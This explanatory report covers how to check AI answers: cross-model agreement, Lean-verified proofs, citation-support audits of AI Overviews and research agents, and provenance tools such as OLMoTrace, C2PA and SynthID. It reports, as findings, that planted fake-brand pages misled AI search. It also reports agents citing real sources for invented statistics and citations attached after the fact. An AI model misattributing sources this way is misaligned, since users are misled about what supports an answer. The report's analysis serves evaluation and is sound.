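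Comparing models' answers works better in mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had models from different families each solve a problem once, without seeing one another's work. Their wrong answers tended to differ, so the right one usually prevailed. Shared errors, which limit this method, were close to zero in mathematics but not in science. One likely reason is that a calculation can produce many different wrong answers. If two independent sources are each right 90% of the time and spread their errors evenly over nine wrong answers, an answer they agree on is right 99.9% of the time. A user can therefore rely more on two models that separately reach the same unusual number than on two that both answer yes.

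### Asking an AI to check an AI

Users often test an answer by asking the same chatbot again. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making AI systems more reliable through voting, assumes that repeated runs of one model err independently if each run uses a different random seed, the number that determines the random part of the model's word choice. Repetition can remove errors caused by this randomness. But if the model learned the wrong dose of a drug in training, that dose may come up on most runs and win the vote.

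A related model used as a checker has some of the same weakness. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company or design family to mark the answers of the others. Each marker overestimated weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it made the same mistake. This overestimation was greatest for models from the marker's own company or family. Markers also underestimated stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. A user who asks a stronger model to check a weaker one will catch some errors, but the remaining errors are disproportionately ones that both models make.

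A check by an AI is better when its result depends on something outside the model. For example, a second chatbot can open the paracetamol leaflet and compare the number there with the one in the first AI's answer. It can still misread the leaflet, but its result no longer depends only on what it learned in training. The leaflet is then the independent source, and the chatbot saves the user from having to read it.

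### Several pages with one origin

When a web search returns many pages making the same claim, the strength of their support depends on how many reached the claim separately. If nine health sites have all copied a dose from a tenth, the ten pages contain one source's evidence. AI can make such copying circular when a model writes a page containing an error, a search system retrieves the page, and a chatbot cites it in support of the same error. A user who follows the link then finds what looks like confirmation. An AI-written page can still be useful, since it may accurately summarise a regulator's guidance, and people also copy from one another.

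Ahrefs, a company that sells software for improving search rankings, tested how AI systems handle planted information. According to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*, Ahrefs invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei, placed conflicting stories about it around the web, and asked eight AI platforms 56 questions about it. Almost every platform repeated invented details from other sites, although an official page for the brand denied them. The journalist Roger Montti disputed Ahrefs's conclusions. It is also easier to mislead AI systems about an invented brand, because nobody else has written about it, whereas false pages about paracetamol would have to compete with decades of accurate ones.

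Claims about AI-written pages can have the same problem. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) reported that two independent audits, one by Trellner Research and one by Haus Research, had found serious faults in the sources used by Perplexity, an AI search engine. Trellner's report, TR-2026-009, claimed that three linked websites had produced 215,128 machine-made "best software" pages and had become a major source for Perplexity's product recommendations.

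Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, doubted that the two organisations were separate. They wrote that the two websites had the same layout, both had been registered the day before, and they could find no trace of the people named as leaders. Commenters in another discussion there noted that one user had submitted both audits, and they thought an AI had written the Trellner report. Enterprise DNA's *Two independent audits find Perplexity citing sources that don't say what it claims*, a news item from a company that sells AI tools, also presented the audits as independent.

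Anonymous comments are weak evidence too, and the count of pages could still be correct. But if the commenters are right, anyone who used one audit to support the other counted a single source twice. The figure is not a sound measurement of AI-written sources unless someone unconnected with Trellner repeats the count.

### Whether independent sources are becoming scarcer

Copied pages are harmless as long as enough people still do original work that exposes errors. News outlets do much of this work for current events, and many depend on search engines for readers. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on Google's search results page, may answer a reader's question before the reader visits any news site.

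Traffic from Google Search to more than 2,500 news websites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* (2026) reports these figures, which come from the analytics company Chartbeat and appear in the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026. The Reuters Institute did not conclude that AI alone caused the fall. Audiences were already moving to social media and video, and the use of news websites and apps had dropped by 12 percentage points since 2020.

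These figures measure visits, and an outlet that loses a third of its search visitors can still publish as many original reports as before. But it may struggle to pay for them, because it has fewer readers to show advertisements to and fewer chances to win subscribers. The share of people who pay for online news stayed at 17% across the 20 countries where the report tracks it, so subscriptions were not obviously making up for the loss. If outlets respond by employing fewer reporters, the number of news pages might hardly change while more of those pages repeat the same few first-hand accounts. Showing that this has happened would require counting original reports or reporters.

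The risk also varies by subject. Medicine leaflets and court judgments do not depend on search traffic for funding, so they could remain available while local reporting declined.

### A proof that a computer has checked

Mathematics has a check that shares very little with the AI whose work it tests. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This usually takes a computer because there are so many steps. In Lean, a program for checking such proofs, a person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language. Lean's core component, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. A model can write an invalid step that would persuade a tired reader, but the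 kernel rejects it however fluently it is written.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a good example. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying all the settings takes about 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that takes about 1.6^n steps, which is faster but still exponential. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method could do fundamentally better. Their hypothesis is that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

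OpenAI announced an AI-generated refutation on 26 October 2026 and published a Lean proof with it. The main part of the new algorithm's running time is 2 raised to a power proportional to n × log log n / √(log n). This power grows more slowly than n, so for any constant c > 0 it falls below cn once the puzzle is large enough. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time, in which log log n is squared. That running time still refutes the hypothesis, but the Lean proof does not confirm the exact running time given in the paper.

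Researchers then worked through the argument themselves. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, lists simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali that appeared within two days of the announcement. Kintali's proof simplifies OpenAI's, so it is not a separate discovery, but it is still a valuable check because someone who rebuilds an argument in a simpler form is likely to notice a step that does not work. Anthropic also released its own proof, and OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study OpenAI's result.

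Fortnow had not personally verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Hardwig defended this kind of dependence on other people's work. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman also accepts Lean-verified results, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) calls this basically an appeal to authority. Friedman does not claim to know that OpenAI's results are true without having studied them. This authority is unusually open, since anyone with the published files and enough computing power can rerun the check.

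### What people still have to check

The kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement it was given, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately exploited this gap with Goldbach's conjecture, the unsolved question of whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

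Lean's ordinary subtraction for whole numbers never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 comes out as 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that two primes add up exactly to the target with a requirement that their sum minus the target equal zero under this subtraction. The primes 3 and 3 then pass for a target of 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. Six separate kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because it is valid for the statement as written. All six checked the same statement, so their agreement could not expose the mistake in it.

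Lean accepts the word *sorry* as a placeholder for a missing proof. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) notes that a collection of Lean files can pass the compiler even though its main theorem depends on a *sorry* elsewhere, or proves something weaker than the accompanying paper promises. Tools can find the placeholders automatically, but deciding whether the Lean theorem means the same thing as the paper's claim takes judgement.

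Mistakes in formal statements are common even when specialists write them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people translated into Lean and reviewed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then searched them for errors and found mistakes in 11 of the translations. For another seven, they found that the original paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. People reviewed these findings and corrected the problems before releasing the dataset.

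People also catch errors that AI reviewers miss. In the project that *AI4SLT* (2026) describes, three false statements written by AI agents survived several rounds of the agents' own review. The agents kept failing to complete the proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples and saw that the statements were wrong. *M2F* (2026), which presents a system for translating textbooks and papers into Lean, requires a human expert to compare each theorem used in its evaluation with the original text, because AI reviewers may share the failings of the AI that translated it. In these cases people and AI were useful checks on each other because they missed different things.

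In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien compared the formal statement about the Exponential Time Hypothesis with the intended result and found that it correctly expresses that result for the weaker running time. The comparison takes some expertise, because a reader has to examine how the Lean files define a puzzle, a computer and a unit of time. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) explains that even an obviously fast combination of simple operations can be very complicated to prove fast in Lean. Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility for any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. The theorem is therefore correct but does not mean that practical software will soon run faster.

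A formal proof may also differ from the paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two for OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. They argue that some supporting results are weaker in the Lean version than in the paper. This does not undermine the theorem Lean checked, but it means the check does not cover every step in the paper.

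Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without code because of a sign error, a type of error that a kernel, the program that checks Lean proofs, would normally catch. The post recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and says that in many cases nobody had yet done them systematically. Lean has also had a soundness bug, which affected its ability to reject false proofs. Using separate kernels helps because they are likely to have different bugs. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch worries more that Lean may be verifying a different theorem from the one people intended.

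The kernel saves people a lot of effort even when they have to check the theorem's statement and definitions themselves, because reading those is usually much less work than following the whole proof. Few everyday questions can be divided this way. The daily limit for paracetamol, for example, rests on trials and on judgements about acceptable risk, which no program can derive from axioms.

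## How well do the cited sources support AI answers?

Many everyday AI answers come with a link, and opening it is usually the quickest way for a user to check the answer. The link helps only if the page supports the answer. In 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews, the share of claims supported by the cited pages ranged from about half to 89%, depending on the questions and on what the auditors counted.

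### How a link comes to be attached

The most direct method is for the model to cite sources as it writes. The system labels each retrieved page and tells the model to add the right labels to its sentences. The model generates these labels the same way it generates the rest of the answer, so it can write a wrong label as easily as a wrong fact. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) explain in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that citations made this way may reflect what the model used, but are not guaranteed to.

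A system can also add links after the model has finished writing, by searching for pages that match the model's sentences. In some of these systems the model reads retrieved pages before writing, and in others it answers from training alone.

Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, pass information through several models before it reaches the reader. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. In a typical agent, one model condenses the pages a search found, another turns the results into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the notes into a report. At each stage, a model can drop a link or attach it to a sentence the linked page does not support.

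### Two ways to count

Auditors generally use two measures, which *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines for AI search. Citation recall is the share of an answer's factual statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about paracetamol in four sentences and links to three pages, A, B and C.

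| Sentence in the answer | Linked pages | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| An adult can take up to eight 500mg tablets in 24 hours. | A and B | Both give this limit |
| Doses should be at least four hours apart. | A | A gives this interval |
| People under 50kg may need a lower dose. | C | C is about paracetamol but does not mention weight |
| Some cold remedies also contain paracetamol. | None | |

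The linked pages fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the four links support their sentences, so precision is 75%. All four sentences are true, but neither measure depends on that.

An answer can also score high on one measure and still be poorly cited. Deleting the link to page C would raise precision to 100% without helping anyone check the sentence about weight. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer citing every page on the internet for every statement would have high recall and low precision. They also let pages support a sentence jointly. If a sentence says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and each of two cited pages supports one of those claims, the sentence counts as supported and both links count as correct.

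Liu and colleagues had people judge how four AI search engines from early 2023, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, answered 1,450 questions. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%, close to the figures in the paracetamol example. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that some systems copied closely from their sources, which kept the citations accurate but filled the answers with less relevant text.

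### AI Overviews on trending searches

The largest recent audit is much more favourable. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending searches to Google from the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 7,583 produced an AI Overview. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compared each with the text of the pages its overview cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims.

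The most common failure, affecting 7.0% of claims, was that no cited page mentioned the claim. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on a site called AXS, which none of its sources mentioned. A cited page contradicted another 2.7% of claims. For example, an overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, while its sources described a flight that loops around the Moon without entering orbit. In the remaining failures, which made up 1.4% of claims, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

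The true failure rate could be lower than 11.0%, because Xu and colleagues did not fetch pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather answers also did badly because the forecast pages had often changed before the researchers collected them, which had little to do with Google's accuracy.

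The method may also overstate the support a user would find. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, and the median overview cited eight pages. A user who opens only the link beside a sentence could miss support on another cited page. More than half of the searches were about sport, so the result may be a poor guide to the questions on which people most need a reliable answer.

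Xu and colleagues also scored the credibility of the cited websites and found it largely independent of whether the pages supported the claims. Google therefore could not fix the problem just by citing more credible websites. Seeing a respected newspaper cited beside a sentence also gives a user little reason to think the sentence matches what the newspaper published.

### AI Overviews on medical questions

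Support was much weaker in an audit of medical questions. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. In one question, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

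The overviews contained 24,060 statements, about half of which had citations that the researchers could check. An AI classifier judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of these statements. In a sample of 100 statements, the classifier was stricter than human readers. After correcting for this, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that 56.7% were supported, with a wide plausible range of 45.3% to 68.6% because the sample was small.

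These percentages leave out factual statements with no citation, which made up another 20.8% of all statements. Citation recall would count them as unsupported. If they are added to the statements the researchers could check, the cited pages support only about 40% of the total, even with the corrected figure. Sources were also missing more often where mistakes could do more harm. Overviews had none for 17.6% of high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones. Long questions accounted for some of this difference, which shrank when the researchers looked only at short ones.

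Agnoli and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 to mark the overviews against the physicians' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim.

The share of supported statements was almost unrelated to the combined score for accuracy and completeness, with a correlation of 0.01. Overviews with no sources scored 40.4% on average, and those with sources scored 39.2%. For short questions, there was a very weak correlation of 0.06. A user therefore can't take good citation support as a sign that an overview is medically sound. A well-supported overview may accurately repeat a poor page or leave out a warning that a patient needed.

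### Correct answers without full support

An overview can also be correct when the sources it links to don't support it. At the request of The New York Times, Oumi, a start-up that develops AI models for checking claims, ran searches using questions from SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. GPT-5 judged whether each overview contained the correct answer, and Oumi's own model judged whether the sources supported each claim. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi ran the tests in October, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the overviews, and again in February, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

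Accuracy had improved with the new model, and in February about 91% of the overviews had the correct answer. But 56% of these correct overviews linked to sites that did not fully support them, up from 37% in October. By Oumi's count, this left 39% of all overviews both correct and fully supported.

Oumi applied a stricter test for support than for correctness. An overview was correct if it answered the question, but fully supported only if the sources backed every claim in it. An overview that gave the right year for a battle but added an unsupported detail about the general would count as correct but not fully supported. The sources supported 67% of individual claims. Oumi checked claims only against the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it counted evidence elsewhere on the page as missing, even though a reader might have found it.

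Google told reporters that the study had ["serious holes"], objecting that SimpleQA does not resemble real searches and contains some wrong answers. Oumi replied that Gemini models score about the same on a corrected version that Google prefers. This addresses the wrong answers but not whether the questions resemble real searches. The manual check of the judging models also covered only a small sample, including 25 accurate overviews.

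### Chatbots on the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is one of the largest tests of chatbots. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers about current affairs from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the German broadcaster DW (2025), they judged about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

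AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that the journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. These figures describe the assistants of 2025, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated them in July 2026, when the EBU called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of AI-written news.

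### Research agents that read more and cite worse

Even research agents, which search for longer and are built to produce reports with references, often give citations that don't support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents in *Cited but Not Verified*, using questions from a pool of 130. Their program opened each link, and a language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific claim. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the claim.

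Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supporting citations, at 77%, but the share for its successor, Opus 4.6, was 54%. The share also fell from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4, while it rose from 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59% for Sonnet 4.6. Companies have since released stronger models, but these results and Oumi's give no reason to assume that citation support improves automatically with ability.

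Two models' citations became less reliable when the models were allowed to search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the models' claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model combining many passages is more likely to confuse which fact came from which page.

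Their method may exaggerate the failures because, when a link followed several unlinked sentences, the program applied it to all of them, including some it may not have been intended to support. Other tests have produced higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

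Hirsch and colleagues ran three open-source research agents on 20 research questions and recorded the input and output of each model inside them to find where support from sources is lost. Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. These figures rely on an AI judge, which chose the same category as human readers for 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

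In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors in final reports were claims that went beyond the material given to the model that wrote them. In the rest, the material supported the sentence, but a model had left out a necessary link or relied on a note that already lacked one. Both kinds of error look like unsupported sentences to a reader, but in the second kind the agent may have found good evidence that the report failed to link to.

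TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, failed differently. About 95% of its errors were unsupported claims, and it repeatedly cited real sources for precise statistics it had invented.

Some of the lost links look recoverable. AI-Q made mistakes in 3.8% of the passages it copied from single pages, but in 70.8% of the sentences in its research notes, which combine several pages. Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator the copied passages instead of the notes. In a separate test, they told it not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, each change raised recall from 64.5% to almost 70% and improved precision, without noticeably changing report quality. The gain in recall was not much larger than the statistical uncertainty in the scores, so the tests need repeating on more questions.

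### Why a real page can mislead more than an invented one

Wallat and colleagues note that invented sources are relatively easy to spot. A made-up web address usually leads to an error page, and a search for a made-up article finds nothing. A search of a legal database would have exposed the court decisions that ChatGPT invented in *Mata v. Avianca*. A user can detect an invented source without understanding the subject, and software can test links automatically.

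Invented links were still a common complaint in March 2025. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave the tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They had chosen excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. Even so, some tools made up links, and some cited copies of the article on other sites. A copy is harder to notice than a broken link because it contains the text the reader expects, even though the publisher is wrong.

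Invented links were much rarer in the 2026 tests of leading models, so most of the remaining failures involve real pages. In Onweller and colleagues' test, nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% led to a page on the right topic, but only 47.7% supported the claim. If every supporting page was also on topic, about 46% of its citations led to a relevant page that did not support the claim. A user who opened the links but read only the headlines would have accepted almost all of these citations.

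Confirming that a page does not support a claim also takes longer than confirming that it does. A reader who finds the eight-tablet limit in the second paragraph can stop there, but one who doesn't find it has to read the whole page, and perhaps the other linked pages, before concluding that it is missing. Omission, which takes readers the most work to confirm, was the most common failure in Xu and colleagues' audit.

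In specialist fields, reading the whole page may not be enough, since a lawyer must also work out whether a judgment is binding and still good law. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) found that leading AI legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, even though they search databases of real law. The paper counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools have changed since those tests, but a database of genuine cases still can't ensure that a model applies them correctly.

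### Links that played no part in the answer

A citation can also be correct without having influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the page before answering, the page supports the statement, and the page helped cause the model to make it. In their example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. It may have taken the answer from a retrieved page, or it may have generated it from training and then cited a page that supports it, and the answer and link would look the same either way.

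In one experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model had not relied on the page it cited. That is the highest rate observed, and the models tested are now old, so it is not an estimate for current products. But the experiment shows that unfaithful citations can occur even when a model retrieves the pages first and adds the links as it writes.

Whether the model used the cited source matters less for checking. If the NHS page gives the eight-tablet limit, it is good evidence for that limit either way. But a system that writes an answer first and then looks for agreement may find a page that agrees even when most pages do not. Checking the packet leaflet is a fairer test, because nobody chose the leaflet for matching the answer.

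A user can't trace an answer through an unfaithful citation, because the model didn't use the cited source to produce the answer. Suppose a chatbot gives an outdated dose that it learned in training and links to a page with the same outdated dose. A user might find the mistake and persuade the publisher to correct the page, but the chatbot could go on giving the old dose. The user could check the page's author, date and history and still not know where the chatbot's answer came from.

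The medical audit found that overviews without sources scored as well as those with them. One possible explanation is that the citations were added after the answers were written. Agnoli and colleagues also suggest that the overviews may draw mainly on what Gemini learned in training, or that the cited pages may be out of date. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would need to compare Gemini's answers to the same questions with and without retrieved pages.

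## Can a claim be traced to its origin?

A cited page may have played no part in an answer, so a person who wants the real origin has to examine the text the model learned from, the file that carries the content, or the computation that produced the answer. People call all three provenance, but a record of one reveals little about the others. For example, a signed medicine leaflet shows who published it, but not which documents a chatbot learned the dose from.

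### Matching an answer to training text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the entire training data of the institute's OLMo models for phrases that also appear in a model's answer (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). One model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments).

Scanning all this text for every answer would take too long, so the tool uses an index prepared in advance. The index treats each position in the training data as the start of a passage and sorts the passages alphabetically. To look up part of an answer, the tool finds where it would fall in the sorted list. Because the list is alphabetical, one of the two passages next to that place must share the longest opening with it. The tool therefore needs only one lookup from each starting point in the answer to find the longest match beginning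 there.

The tool discards matches that run past the end of a sentence, cut a word in half or lie inside a longer match. It then keeps the longest and most unusual ones, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, and fetches up to ten documents for each. Finally, it merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the question and answer. The whole search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

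*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of an AI answer that is a short biography of Celine Dion. Phrases that match the training data include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988", but they may appear in different documents. If a chatbot wrongly said that eight 1g paracetamol tablets a day were safe, "eight tablets in 24 hours" and "1g tablets" could both match accurate pages.

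Liu, Blanton and colleagues also warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. Thousands of pages may contain the same phrase, in which case the tool picks ten at random. The model may also have learned the fact from a page that words it differently. When GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

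Rewording makes exact matching much less useful. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into shorter ones that many programs share. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token passages, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on how high the true source ranked in the results. Paraphrased prose should cause similar trouble, though the test covered only code.

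The matches can still help with fact-checking. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in training documents, and a user could open the original web page for one of those documents and judge whether to believe it. But this kind of search requires the full training data, which commercial developers often keep private. A developer could run the search itself and show users the matches, but outsiders could not confirm that it had covered all the data. The matches might also expose personal information or copyrighted text.

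### Estimating which documents shaped an answer

Influence methods are meant to identify the causes of an answer by estimating how it would change if the model had trained without a particular document, or had given that document more or less weight. Retraining the model without each document in turn would test this directly, but would take billions of training runs. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to modern machine learning in 2017, make the estimate from the finished model.

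The method first calculates how learning from the document would push the model's parameters. It then calculates which push would make the answer more likely, and compares the two. In symbols, the influence of a document z on an answer q is

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. Its gradient, ∇L, lists how the loss changes with each parameter. H describes how the gradient of the total training loss changes as the parameters move, and the calculation uses it to adjust for parameter changes that would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion times a billion entries, so practical methods approximate it. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

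Many answers have no single influential document. Suppose a model learned the eight-tablet limit for paracetamol from a thousand pages. Removing any one page leaves 999 others that give the limit, so each page's influence is close to zero. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies such redundancy as one reason attribution methods perform worse. A document with a low influence score may therefore still be one of the origins of a claim.

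To test these methods, researchers need cases where they know the source. *TRAK* (2023) used a benchmark in which researchers train a model further on a set of short texts, pick out facts that it gets right only after this training, and check whether a method finds the texts that state them. Simple keyword search often beat influence methods on tests like this, because a text that states a fact usually shares words with it.

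*DATE-LM* (2025) made the comparison between influence-type methods and keyword search fairer by consistently altering the answers in the training data, which broke the overlap in wording. Influence-type methods then did better, and removing the documents these methods picked out changed the model's factual answers the most. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses invented facts, so the model could only have learned them from the documents the researchers wrote.

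Methods that work on a small, controlled set of documents may not work on the vast text used in a model's original training. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates influence functions in that setting, cites earlier work suggesting that the scores mostly reflect a text's surface form and are poor at recovering facts. The highest-scoring documents for a claim about a paracetamol dose might be laid out like a medicine leaflet but not mention paracetamol. At present, these methods are more useful to developers looking for the cause of a fault than to someone who wants to know whether a dose is right.

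### Signing a file

The main standard for recording the provenance of a photograph, video or document comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The records, called Content Credentials, are attached to the file.

When a camera or program creates a file, it writes statements about the file, such as when it was made, on what device and whether AI generated it. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. It then signs the statements and the hash with a secret key and attaches a certificate identifying the key's owner. An editing program can add a new signed record that refers back to the old one. Anyone who opens the file can recalculate the hash, check the signature and see whether the certificate comes from an issuer they trust.

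A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed these statements about this content, but not that the statements are true. If the NHS signed a PDF of its paracetamol guidance, a reader could confirm that nobody had changed the eight-tablet limit since the NHS issued it, but the signature would be just as valid if the limit were wrong. A photographer can also sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene.

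Sometimes even the statement about how a file was made is false. In 2025 a photographer found that the multiple-exposure mode of Nikon's Z6III camera could produce a valid credential for an image the camera had not taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates.

Credentials are also easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without its record, and many websites remove attached data when they compress an upload. Anyone who wants to hide a file's origin can also remove the record deliberately. Some systems therefore keep a copy of the record in a database and use a watermark or a digital fingerprint of the image to find it. A missing credential is weak evidence of anything, since a genuine photograph may have lost its credential and most older files never had one.

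### Watermarking AI output

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive some changes that remove a credential. Google's SynthID marks images by changing pixels in a pattern that people cannot see but a detection program can recognise. For text, it slightly changes how the model chooses words, as Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *Nature* in 2024.

In a simplified version of SynthID, a secret key and the preceding tokens assign each possible next token a 0 or a 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. The system draws two tokens according to the model's usual probabilities and keeps one with a 1 if it can. Ordinary text scores 0.5 per token on average. When the two draws are different tokens, at least one has a 1 in three cases out of four, so the average rises to 0.75. SynthID itself runs many rounds of this kind, and a detector with the key checks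 whether the passage's average is unusually high.

The method works only when the model has a choice of words. If only one next token is possible, both draws are the same and the average stays at 0.5. An accurate answer about paracetamol has to give the limit as "eight", so a short factual answer carries a weaker mark than a story of the same length. Thorough paraphrasing or translation weakens the mark further because it replaces the tokens. A detected watermark shows only that a particular company's system probably wrote the text. Correct and incorrect doses carry the same mark, and text without one could come from a person or from a model that does not use SynthID.

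### Whether labels reach people

Credentials and watermarks help ordinary users only if the platforms where they see content display them. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description, where viewers had to look for it. In a larger test the same month, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI-generated material on five platforms, which correctly labelled about 30% of them. Both tests took place before the marking duties described below applied, so they measure what companies did voluntarily.

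Showing more labels could also make people doubt honest content. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with and without provenance information. The information often made people doubt deceptive posts, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some people also came to disbelieve honest posts. This is a serious drawback when platforms routinely damage or remove the records, because viewers can't easily tell whether a forger broke a record or a website broke it while resizing a photograph.

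### Which marking duties apply in December 2026

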